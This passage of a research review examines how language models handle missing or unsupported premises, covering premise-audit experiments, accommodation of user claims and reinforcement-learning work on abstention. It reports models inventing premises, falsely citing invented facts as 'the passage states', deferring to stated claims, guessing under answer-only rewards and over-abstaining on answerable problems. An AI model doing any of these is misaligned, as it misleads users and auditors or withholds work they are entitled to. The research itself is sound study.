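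Neither the birthplace nor the price is in the original problem, so a validator that compares premises with that problem should reject both. Madiraju calls the birthplace inert and the price actionable, or usable. The experiment varied both this property and whether the premise concerned a person in the problem or a stranger, with 150 items for each of the four combinations. It tested four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with about 2 to 26 billion parameters. This table gives the results for premises about a person in the problem. "Flagged" means the response said the question couldn't be answered from what was given, and "answered" means it gave an answer anyway.

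| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Across all the combinations, a usable premise lowered flagging by 8 to 30 points and raised answering by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family, but Gemma-4-26B also ran at lower numerical precision and on different software, so size may not be the reason.

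The contrast is less direct than it looks. When the question mentions Ohio, the model lacks a price whether or not it accepts the birthplace, so it has a reason to flag the problem. Its reply never disputed that Jones was born in Ohio, and it may have accepted both premises just as readily. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, also stated in the title, that the models mostly check whether they have enough to produce an answer, and that a usable premise passes this check even when nothing supports it.

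A response could also count as both flagged and answered. Gemma-4-26B flagged 79% of the usable items and answered 49%, so at least 27% of its responses did both, and at most 21% used the premise without flagging it. For Qwen2.5-3B, that upper limit is 53%. The scoring penalizes good conditional replies. "If Jones sells each for $3, the total is $42" would count as an answer without a flag, although it is close to what the third Audit-of-Understanding prompt requests.

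A program scored the responses by searching for set phrases. Madiraju checked 40 responses by hand and found that the original rule had missed answers to 21.3% of the usable items and 4.0% of the inert ones. Correcting the rule made the effect larger, but 40 responses are too few to rule out other scoring errors.

### Asserted facts and corrupted steps

Madiraju also compared asking about a missing fact with asserting it. When asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model answered that the passage didn't give the number. When told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asked for the total population, it answered 4,800. On the GSM8K word problems, asserting the missing fact lowered how often models flagged it from 87% to 49% for Gemma-4-E2B, from 67% to 39% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 83% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B.

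On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 95% of the facts when the question asked about them but only 53% when it asserted them. Both Qwen models flagged at least 97% of the asserted facts, slightly more than when the question only asked about them, which suggests that the effect doesn't always occur. Madiraju calls the Qwen results uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum, but the prediction was that flagging would fall, and a rate near the maximum has room to fall, as Gemma's did.

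Other work suggests that more forceful assertions have more influence. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models defer more to a statement than to a question, and more still to a conviction. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, the most forceful prompts demanded an evidence-based article supporting a claim. Even with reasoning turned on, models failed to challenge 37–70% of the false claims in these prompts. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them, so, as with missing premises, noticing a doubt didn't necessarily change the answer.

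In some of the SQuAD responses, the model wrote "The passage states" and then quoted the invented premise. This false statement about the source would be a serious problem in an audit, because a person who checks the validator's work relies on its stated reasons, and here the reason would be a made-up citation.

The last supporting test used only Gemma-4-E2B. Madiraju took a chain of reasoning and either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one. In the complete pens problem, for example, Madiraju might delete the line that gives the cost of four pens as $12, or change the $12 to $15. The model can recalculate the total from the price and the number of pens in either case, but it can correct the $15 only if it doesn't take that figure as given.

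| Position of the value | Correct answer after deletion | Correct answer after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 19% |
| Middle | 78% | 23% |
| Late | 98% | 35% |

The model flagged the wrong value only 34% of the time. This result is harder to excuse than the $42 case, because the wrong value contradicts the problem and the model had everything it needed to find the error.

### Accepting what the questioner says

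An answer of $42 may be exactly what the person asking wanted. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) described a "rule of accommodation" for conversation. When someone says something that requires a presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. If a colleague mentions that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who didn't know he had children now take it for granted that he does. In baseball, by contrast, a batter needs four balls to walk to first base, and setting off after three doesn't change the count.

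The question about Jones's price, by contrast, states its premise outright. Madiraju cites Lewis and accepts $42 as a legitimate conditional answer, because the main experiment did not instruct the models to reject premises introduced in the question. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use accommodation to explain why language models fail to challenge users' harmful beliefs, which is a more worrying behaviour.

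That explanation doesn't justify the behaviour, because Lewis's rule leaves the listener free to object. According to *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), whether people go along with a false presupposition depends strongly on its plausibility and the context. A price of $3 in a school problem is plausible and harmless. A patient's false belief that a disease is untreatable may also be plausible, but a helpful listener who knew it was false would object.

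Some evidence also suggests that models aren't merely going along with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. When the claim was the user's own belief, it moved the models' answers by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see them. Claims from sources described as reliable moved the answers far more, and results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive. The models seem to have treated the claims as evidence. But these claims were wrong answers, not assumptions made for a calculation, so the study doesn't show how the models treated Jones's price.

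Accommodating an unsupported premise makes most sense when the person asking is entitled to set the terms of the question. Search results, tools and other AI systems usually aren't entitled to do that. The justification doesn't apply at all when the audited model generates the premise itself. For example, if the decomposition step produces "Maya buys 3 pens", no user has asked the model to suppose it.

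When an unsupported premise comes from the user, a conditional answer avoids most of the conflict. "The problem gives no price, but at $3 each the total is $42" does what the user asked and shows which premise lacks support.

### An instruction to use only the source

Researchers could distinguish cooperation from a failed check by repeating the experiment and telling the models to rely only on the original problem and treat anything introduced in the question as unverified. If the models then flagged Jones's price, their earlier answers were probably cooperative. If they still answered $42, they would be failing a check they had been told to make. Madiraju identifies this as one of the most important missing controls and leaves it to future work. The instruction would need careful wording, because models could easily take "the given information" to include a price introduced with "given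 that".

Several experiments test part of this question. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used a two-sentence prompt that told a model to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while accuracy on answerable ones barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%. So a short instruction can make a model abstain more often when information is missing without making it reject many questions it could answer. But the unanswerable questions offered no convenient substitute for the missing information.

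Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, put errors into mathematics problems, for example by stating that 10% of a library's books are in German and later that 20% are. Fifteen models reported between 4% and 41% of the errors without prompting, and between 54% and 78% when told to check the premises. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 4.0% to 74.2%. This suggests that models can check premises but don't by default. However, a model can find these errors from contradictions or bad arithmetic, without checking where a premise came from. Li and colleagues also gave the checking instruction only with flawed problems, so their results don't show how often it would make models reject sound premises.

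*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) does test a source-only instruction. Three small models had to answer from retrieved passages and abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked the answer. When Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, for instance by changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, they answered 41.6% on average. Again, the models seem to have checked only whether the passages contained enough information. But the false statement was in the source, so a model that repeated it was following the instruction. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure, which makes sense for a search system but doesn't help to interpret the Jones result.

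In two other studies, the false premise is in the question and the source refutes it. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave 16 configurations of open models a factual summary of a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi and a false claim that the summary contradicted. How well a model resisted the claim depended more on its family and generation than on its size. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, included questions about, for example, a company's non-existent "Mars division". Models could either answer or refuse with a code for the reason. Across six kinds of flaw in single documents, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the correct code 73.0% of the time. GPT-4o answered few of the flawed questions but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

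When a premise contradicts the problem, the model can find the contradiction, but Jones's price contradicts nothing, so the model can reject it only by noticing that the problem never states it. None of these experiments combines an instruction to use only the source with a usable premise that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Such a test would also need supported premises, because a model could otherwise pass it by rejecting every premise. Shapira and colleagues found that Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from more credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was right in half of the questions in this comparison. Prompts that warned the models against deferring to users also made them less likely to accept reliable sources.

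### A labelling prompt that made things worse

As one remedy, Madiraju prompted Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. The prompt lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 0.608 to 0.392, and lowered the rate of correct rejection on questions with contradictory premises from 0.300 to 0.050.

Madiraju tested one prompt on one model, so the result doesn't establish that labelling fails in general, and Madiraju doesn't claim that it does. It is still a reason for developers to test such an instruction before adding it, since even a sensible-looking one may do harm. The cause is also unclear. The model had to choose a label before working through the problem, which may be too hard for a model of about 2 billion parameters. It may have confused ASK with REJECT, or labelled answerable questions ASK. Madiraju doesn't explain how rejections were scored when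 the prompt requested no labels, so a change in scoring could account for part of the drop from 0.300.

Li and Gu got a much better result, possibly because their prompt offered two options instead of three and Qwen3-4B could reason at length before choosing. Varying the number of labels, the position of the label and the size of the model separately would show which of these matters.

### Judging finished solutions

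Madiraju's test of models as judges is closer to a premise audit in one respect, because a validator judges premises that are already written down. Each judge saw a worked solution and decided whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact.

| Judge | Intact solutions passed | Passed with a step deleted | Passed with a fact invented |
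|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97% | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 98% | 95% | 71% |

The judges passed 78–99% of the solutions with a deleted step, but many of these passes may be legitimate, because the judges only had to decide whether the answer followed. If a solution to the complete pens problem goes straight to $12 + $5 = $17, a reader can infer that $12 is the cost of four pens, and the answer still follows. The test also had no solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would have shown whether the smaller judges could reject anything. Qwen2.5-3B gave the bare verdict "VALID" for 148 of 150 items, so its results are weak evidence about omissions in particular.

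The invented facts matter more for audits than the deleted steps do. Madiraju expected judges to be more lenient towards invented facts, but the three smaller judges treated the two about equally. The largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, was stricter on invented facts, rejecting 29% of the solutions that contained one and 5% of those with a deleted step. It therefore detected some of the inserted material but still passed 71% of those solutions. The judges weighed whole solutions and had no instruction to look for support for each fact, so the 71% isn't quite a rate of wrong acceptance.

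### Why an average β can mislead

Abdaljalil and colleagues' bound on excess risk multiplies the rate of wrong acceptance by the chance that the answer uses an unsupported premise once that premise has passed. If usable premises pass more often than inert ones, these two quantities rise together, and a single β does not show this connection.

Suppose a model invents 100 premises over many questions, of which 90 are inert and 10 are usable. The validator passes 5% of the inert ones and 40% of the usable ones, or 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 premises on average. β is therefore 8.5%, which seems low even though the validator has passed 4 of the 10 premises that could change an answer. If the model always uses those 4 and never uses the inert ones, invented premises will cause 4 errors. Multiplying the average β by the 10% of invented premises that are usable would predict only 0.85 errors, about a fifth of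 the actual number.

The bound allows for this if researchers measure use only among the premises that wrongly passed. In the example, that rate is 4 / 8.5, or about 47%, and multiplying it by β gives the correct 4%. The mistake comes from measuring the two rates on different sets of premises, or from testing a validator mostly on invented facts that nobody would need. Reporting β separately for premises that would change the answer would avoid both problems. A program could identify these premises by adding each one to the question and checking whether the model's answer changes.

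Madiraju's main experiment gives a reason to expect this pattern but doesn't establish it, because the models answered questions and never labelled the premises. A direct test would list "Jones was born in Ohio" and "Jones sells each of them for $3" as premises, show the validator the original problem without either, and compare how often it marks each as supported.

For word problems, a program could also look for numbers in the accepted premises that don't appear in the source. This would catch "Maya buys 4 pens" in the original pens problem, but it would miss "Maya buys 3 pens", because 3 appears in the source as the price of a pen. The program would also wrongly reject totals that follow from the given numbers, unless it could check the arithmetic.

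## Training models to respond when a premise is missing

A premise audit adds a check every time a model answers a question. Developers can also train a model to notice missing premises without that check, so that it answers the pens problem with a question or a formula without first listing the premises. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and the reward each one receives makes similar answers more or less likely.

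### Answer-only rewards favour guessing

Reasoning models often train on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for anything else. A model therefore earns nothing for asking "How many pens does she buy?" or saying "I don't know", while a guess is occasionally rewarded. The problems also include all the information needed to solve them. If a number seems to be missing, the model has overlooked it or still has to derive it, so it is right to carry on. The same habit leads to the answer of $14 in the pens problem, where the number of pens is actually missing.

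*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 competition problems. The models rarely declined unanswerable questions before the training, and almost never did afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set that includes unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

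The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

| Model | UMWP refusals, answer-only | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, answer-only | GSM8K accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |
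| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |

The smallest model needed a 30% share before it learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, also rose from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had started refusing every factual question would have done just as well.

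*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, on a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets include questions like how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight is unknown. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on solvable problems, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less.

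Those two models had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of their model after each stage of training, so the effect of rewards can be tested more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply when the model was learning to imitate example answers. They suggest that too few of those examples involved questions with missing information. Answer-only rewards therefore seem to be one of several causes.

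Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, even with a prompt that warned of missing information. The models usually detected that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. This fits with *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating it. Tsvilodub and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether anything was missing. In small models, this raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

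### Breaking a solvable problem

All of these studies treat abstention as the goal, and Shi and colleagues' reward gives no credit for answering the pens problem with 3n + 5. In Ask-Condition-Abstain reinforcement learning (August 2026), Tong and colleagues instead base rewards on their ranking of replies, which places questions and formulas above abstention.

They made the training problems by damaging solvable ones in three stages:

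1. A language model separates the problem into background, conditions and question, and draws a graph showing how the conditions lead to the answer. In the complete pens problem, "4 pens" and "$3 each" lead to $12, and $12 and "$5" lead to $17.
2. It picks a condition on the path to the answer and breaks it, for example by changing "4 pens" to "some pens".
3. It rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally. A filter, also a language model, discards the result if the original graph was wrong or the new problem is still answerable.

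The graph ensures that the broken condition affects the answer. The method can also remove premises that contain no digits, which the deletion test in *Pause or Fabricate?* can't do. In one edited problem, Rekha sits *with* Shalini and Neetu instead of between them, so the seating order is lost. In another, a function is defined only for numbers below 10, but the problem requires its value at 11.

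### Rewards for five kinds of reply

A language model sorts each reply to a damaged problem into one of the five categories in that ranking, and the category alone determines the reward. The benchmark uses the same categories with scores from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the pens problem | Category | Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many pens does she buy?" | Asking | 1.0 | 100 |
| "3n + 5 dollars, where n is the number of pens" | Conditional answer | 0.6 | 75 |
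| "The total can't be determined" | Abstaining | 0.3 | 50 |
| "Assuming she buys three pens, $14" | Stated assumption | −0.3 | 25 |
| "$14" | Silent invention | −1.0 | 0 |

About 30% of the training problems are damaged. The rest are complete, and the model has to solve them. Suppose a correct answer to a complete problem earns 1, and a wrong answer or a needless question earns 0. If a premise is missing with probability p, and the model solves complete problems of this kind with probability a, the expected rewards are:

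asking = p

answering = (1 − p) × a − p

Asking has the higher expected reward when p is greater than a / (2 + a). This threshold is 33% for an easy problem that the model always solves, but only 9% for a hard one that it solves a fifth of the time. The reward therefore gives a model some incentive to say that information is missing when the problem is merely difficult. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a related side effect, in which a model trained to say "I don't know" also abstains on answerable problems that are too hard for it. Saying "I don't know" to such a problem is honest, but asking for a premise the user has already given is misleading.

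The reward for asking is also the same whether or not the question is useful, as long as the judge puts it in the right category. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead uses information gain, which measures how much the model would learn from a reply.

### A score of about 50 can come from always abstaining

The benchmark has 274 damaged problems that three human experts checked. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from 2025:

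| Method | Missing-premise score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.81 | 83.69% |
| Answer-only training | 8.66 | 93.85% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain training | 51.73 | 91.50% |
| Prompting baseline | 9.58 | – |

Answer-only training made Qwen3-8B much worse at handling missing premises, but Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.28 to 6.18, though both of its scores are very low.

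Ask-Condition-Abstain training's score of 51.73 is less impressive next to the 48.72 from training a model to say "I don't know" than next to 8.66. A model that abstained on every item would score 50, so 48.72 is close to the most that "I don't know" training could be expected to achieve. Ask-Condition-Abstain training rewards the replies that the benchmark scores above 50, using the same rubric, yet its score is only slightly higher. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the shared rubric and recommend independent scoring.

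A three-point gap on 274 items could also be partly chance. But the method beat "I don't know" training in all nine comparisons, across three models and three test sets, so a small advantage under this rubric is probably real. The average doesn't show what mix of replies produced it. The researchers report that abstention appeared early in training and that formulas and questions gradually replaced some of it.

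Human experts agreed with the language-model judge on 95–98% of sampled replies, but those replies came from GPT-5 and a large Qwen model, neither of which had been trained on this reward. A model trained on it may learn to earn credit from the judge with phrases that have little content.

### The prompting baseline is weak

The prompting baseline asks the model to express its uncertainty, but not to list the question's premises or check each one, so its result of 9.58 isn't evidence against a full audit. Tong and colleagues concede that better prompts, or systems that screen a question before answering, might do better. Nobody seems to have compared their training with the three-prompt audit.

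Their own figures suggest that a simple instruction can help a lot. In a separate test, they added a sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The answer-only version of Qwen3-8B then scored 74% for abstaining on UMWP and 52% on the problems from Shi and colleagues. If each abstention earned the usual 50 points, the abstentions alone would give scores of about 37 and 26, compared with the model's scores of 8.84 and 9.41 without the added sentence.

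Shi and colleagues used the same sentence and saw almost no refusals after answer-only training. The results may differ because Qwen3-8B was first trained on Tong and colleagues' synthetic data, so it may already have learned to abstain and needed only the sentence in the prompt to do so. Prompts don't always help, though, as the labelling prompt in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* showed.

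### What the training costs on complete problems

Qwen3-8B scored 91.50% on GSM8K after Ask-Condition-Abstain training and 93.85% after answer-only training, a difference of about 31 problems out of roughly 1,320. Both scores were higher than the starting model's. Training the model to say "I don't know" lowered accuracy by 5.83 points. The published results don't show whether the additional failures were wrong answers or needless questions.

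The cost depends heavily on the share of damaged problems. Tong and colleagues varied it in smaller runs with 10,000 training items:

| Share with a missing premise | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49% | 63.33% |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14% | 60.83% |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10% | 52.56% |

Going from 10% to 30% raises the missing-premise score by 15.5 points and lowers GSM8K accuracy by 2.4 points. Going from 30% to 50% raises the score by only 9.4 more points and lowers accuracy by another 8.

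Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often users leave out a premise. Suppose 5 questions in 100 lack one. A gain of 9.4 points is equivalent to turning about 19% of replies from silent inventions into abstentions, which would improve about one of those 5 answers. An 8-point loss on the other 95 questions would spoil between seven and eight answers. If half the questions lacked a premise, the change would improve about nine answers and spoil four. A developer therefore needs to estimate what share of users' questions lack a premise before choosing the share to include in the training data.

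### Errors in the training labels

The filter in the third stage is a kind of validator, because it checks whether a premise is missing. Human experts labelled 556 candidate problems to test it. The filter classified 93.0% of them correctly, with 94.4% precision and 91.4% recall in detecting unanswerable problems.

These percentages fit only one simple set of counts. About 278 of the problems were unanswerable, and the filter kept 254 of them. The other 278 were answerable, and it wrongly kept 15. It therefore flagged about 5% of complete problems as missing a premise (wrong rejection, α) and failed to flag about 9% of incomplete ones (wrong acceptance, β).

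Overlooking a missing premise does little harm because the filter only discards a usable training problem. Flagging an answerable problem as missing a premise puts a false label into the data. If the 94.4% precision holds across all 120,000 missing-premise problems, about 6,700 of them are answerable.

Precision depends on what share of the damaged problems are truly unanswerable before filtering, and an even split may not be typical. The same error rates would leave only about 800 false labels if that share were 90%, but nearly 15,000 if it were 30%. The researchers don't report the share.

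When a problem is wrongly labelled as missing a premise, a model that correctly answers $17 gets −1.0, and one that asks for a number already in the question gets 1.0. This teaches the model to reject supported premises. At 94.4% precision, such problems would make up less than 2% of all the training data, so the effect may be small, but it could account for some of the loss on GSM8K. Comparing a model trained on a hand-checked subset with one trained on an unchecked subset of the same size would test this.

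Shi and colleagues had a higher error rate. Two of them reviewed a sample of o3-mini's edited problems and judged 86.93% of the edits correct, with only moderate agreement between reviewers. In one of their published examples, the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, and the question is "What is the previous angle?" Many readers would take this odd wording to mean the angle just mentioned and answer 22.5 degrees, which counts as a hallucination under the reward.

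Human checking doesn't remove all such cases. In an example from the 274-item benchmark, Jayant introduces a man as part of his wife's father's extended family, and the question asks how the man is related to Jayant. The researchers fault a model for answering "in-law" because the exact relation is unknown. But "in-law" follows from the premises and is arguably the best answer available.

### Training over several turns

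Tong and colleagues reward the model for asking a question but never answer it, so the model gets no practice in using the reply. *Pause or Fabricate?* (April 2026) adds this practice. Its method, GRIL, makes incomplete problems with the deletion test described earlier and keeps each removed sentence for later.

For the pens problem, training would go like this:

1. The model sees the problem without "Maya buys 4 pens". It can answer or write "insufficient information".
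2. If it answers $14, the program replies that this is incorrect and tells it to try again.
3. If it writes "insufficient information", the program supplies the missing sentence.
4. The model then has to work out $17.

An episode lasts up to four turns. Half of the training problems are complete, and on these the model loses 2 points for claiming that something is missing.

If the two basic rewards are both 1, reporting the gap on the first turn is worth 0.3 and the correct total is worth 0.7. Each earlier failed turn halves the 0.3. A model that guesses $14, is told that it is wrong and then reports the gap still earns 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85, only 0.15 less than if it had reported the gap immediately. With these values, a model that always solves complete problems should report a gap on its first turn only if it estimates at least a 93% chance that one exists, because the reward penalizes a needless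 request much more than a wrong first guess.

That is a problem because real users can't correct the answer as the program does. Someone who asks for Maya's total usually doesn't know it, so they won't reply that $14 is incorrect.

The main test used 865 GSM8K problems with a sentence removed. Each cell below gives the share of gaps the model detected, followed by the share of problems it eventually solved.

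| Model | No hint | Prompt mentioning missing information | Imitation training | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% / 1.8% | 45.7% / 21.0% | 64.6% / 31.6% | 90.8% / 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% / 20.6% | 81.5% / 54.9% | 90.3% / 62.7% | 88.0% / 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% / 16.0% | 79.2% / 44.6% | 82.4% / 48.4% | 84.6% / 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% / 41.3% | 88.9% / 66.7% | 92.8% / 63.6% | 96.5% / 72.8% |

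All four models solved the most problems when trained with GRIL, but for three of them the prompt alone produced most of the improvement in detecting missing premises. Qwen2.5-3B detected slightly more missing premises after imitation training on example dialogues than after GRIL, but solved fewer problems. Much of GRIL's advantage there therefore came from better use of the missing sentence once the model had it.

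An ideal model would need two turns, one to report the gap and one to answer. After GRIL, the models averaged between 2.3 and 2.9 turns, which means many episodes included a wrong answer. If the detection rate includes gaps that a model reported only after hearing that its answer was incorrect, it overstates how well the model would do with a real user.

In a separate test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged 86.1% of the incomplete ones with a precision of 96.1%, which implies false alarms on about 3.5% of complete problems. The 3B model flagged 88.6%, with false alarms on about 1.7%. If 5 questions in 100 were incomplete, each model would correctly flag about four of them, but the 1.5B model would also raise about three false alarms and the 3B model about two.

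GRIL also raised accuracy on the ordinary GSM8K test, from 52.0% to 69.7% for the 1.5B model. The researchers suggest that checking for gaps makes a model read more carefully. But GRIL also rewards correct solutions, and the researchers don't compare it with answer-only training on the same problems. In Tong and colleagues' results, both kinds of training improved the starting model, but answer-only training improved it more.

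In the ablations, all on a small model, the penalty for delay seemed to matter most. Without it, detection fell from 93.6% to 89.4% and the average reply grew from 472 to 838 tokens, but the share of problems solved rose from 61.7% to 65.9%. Changing the weights on detection and solving made little difference. Detection was 95.5% when 50% of the problems were incomplete, 97.3% at 40%, and 87.3% at 30%, so some of these differences may be noise between runs.

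The training transferred to some other conditions. When the simulated user surrounded the missing fact with irrelevant talk, the 1.5B model solved 47.2% of the problems, up from 12.8% before training. It also improved on general-knowledge questions with a sentence removed. But the model never has to work out what to ask for, because the program supplies the missing sentence when the model writes "insufficient information".

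### Leading models in late 2026

The largest model in these training experiments has 14 billion parameters, and neither method seems to have published results on a leading model. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 20.07 on Tong and colleagues' benchmark without special training. The other models they tested scored between about 4 and 12.

GPT-5 does much better when it is invited to ask questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models request one missing value at a time before answering, and report that recent models reliably solved the version based on school mathematics. So the low score on Tong and colleagues' benchmark may partly reflect a habit of answering, which a prompt could change.

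In harder logic puzzles with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking questions too early, although they could solve the puzzles when given all the facts. Listing the premises in an audit might help, since the list would show how many facts are still missing.

Missing attachments are probably easier to notice than missing quantities. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content in 93.8% of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder.

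Models do worst when nothing in the request looks wrong. In recommendation tests by Chen and colleagues, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, models detected 77% of requests for something the catalogue couldn't support but only 10% of vague or incomplete ones. They mostly treated these as ordinary preferences. Someone asking for a book recommendation may want that, since a few suggestions can be more useful than a question.

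Assuming a missing detail is harder to defend in long tasks, where a wrong assumption can waste a lot of work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write reports, on requests with details left out. The agents, including GPT-5.4 with tools, most often went ahead without acknowledging that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued, which didn't reliably improve the answer.

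*AM-Bench* (2026) compares how different omissions affect agents. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73. When the constraint was left out entirely, every completed run violated it. The agents could not have known the constraint without asking, and nothing in the finished work showed the user that anything had gone wrong.
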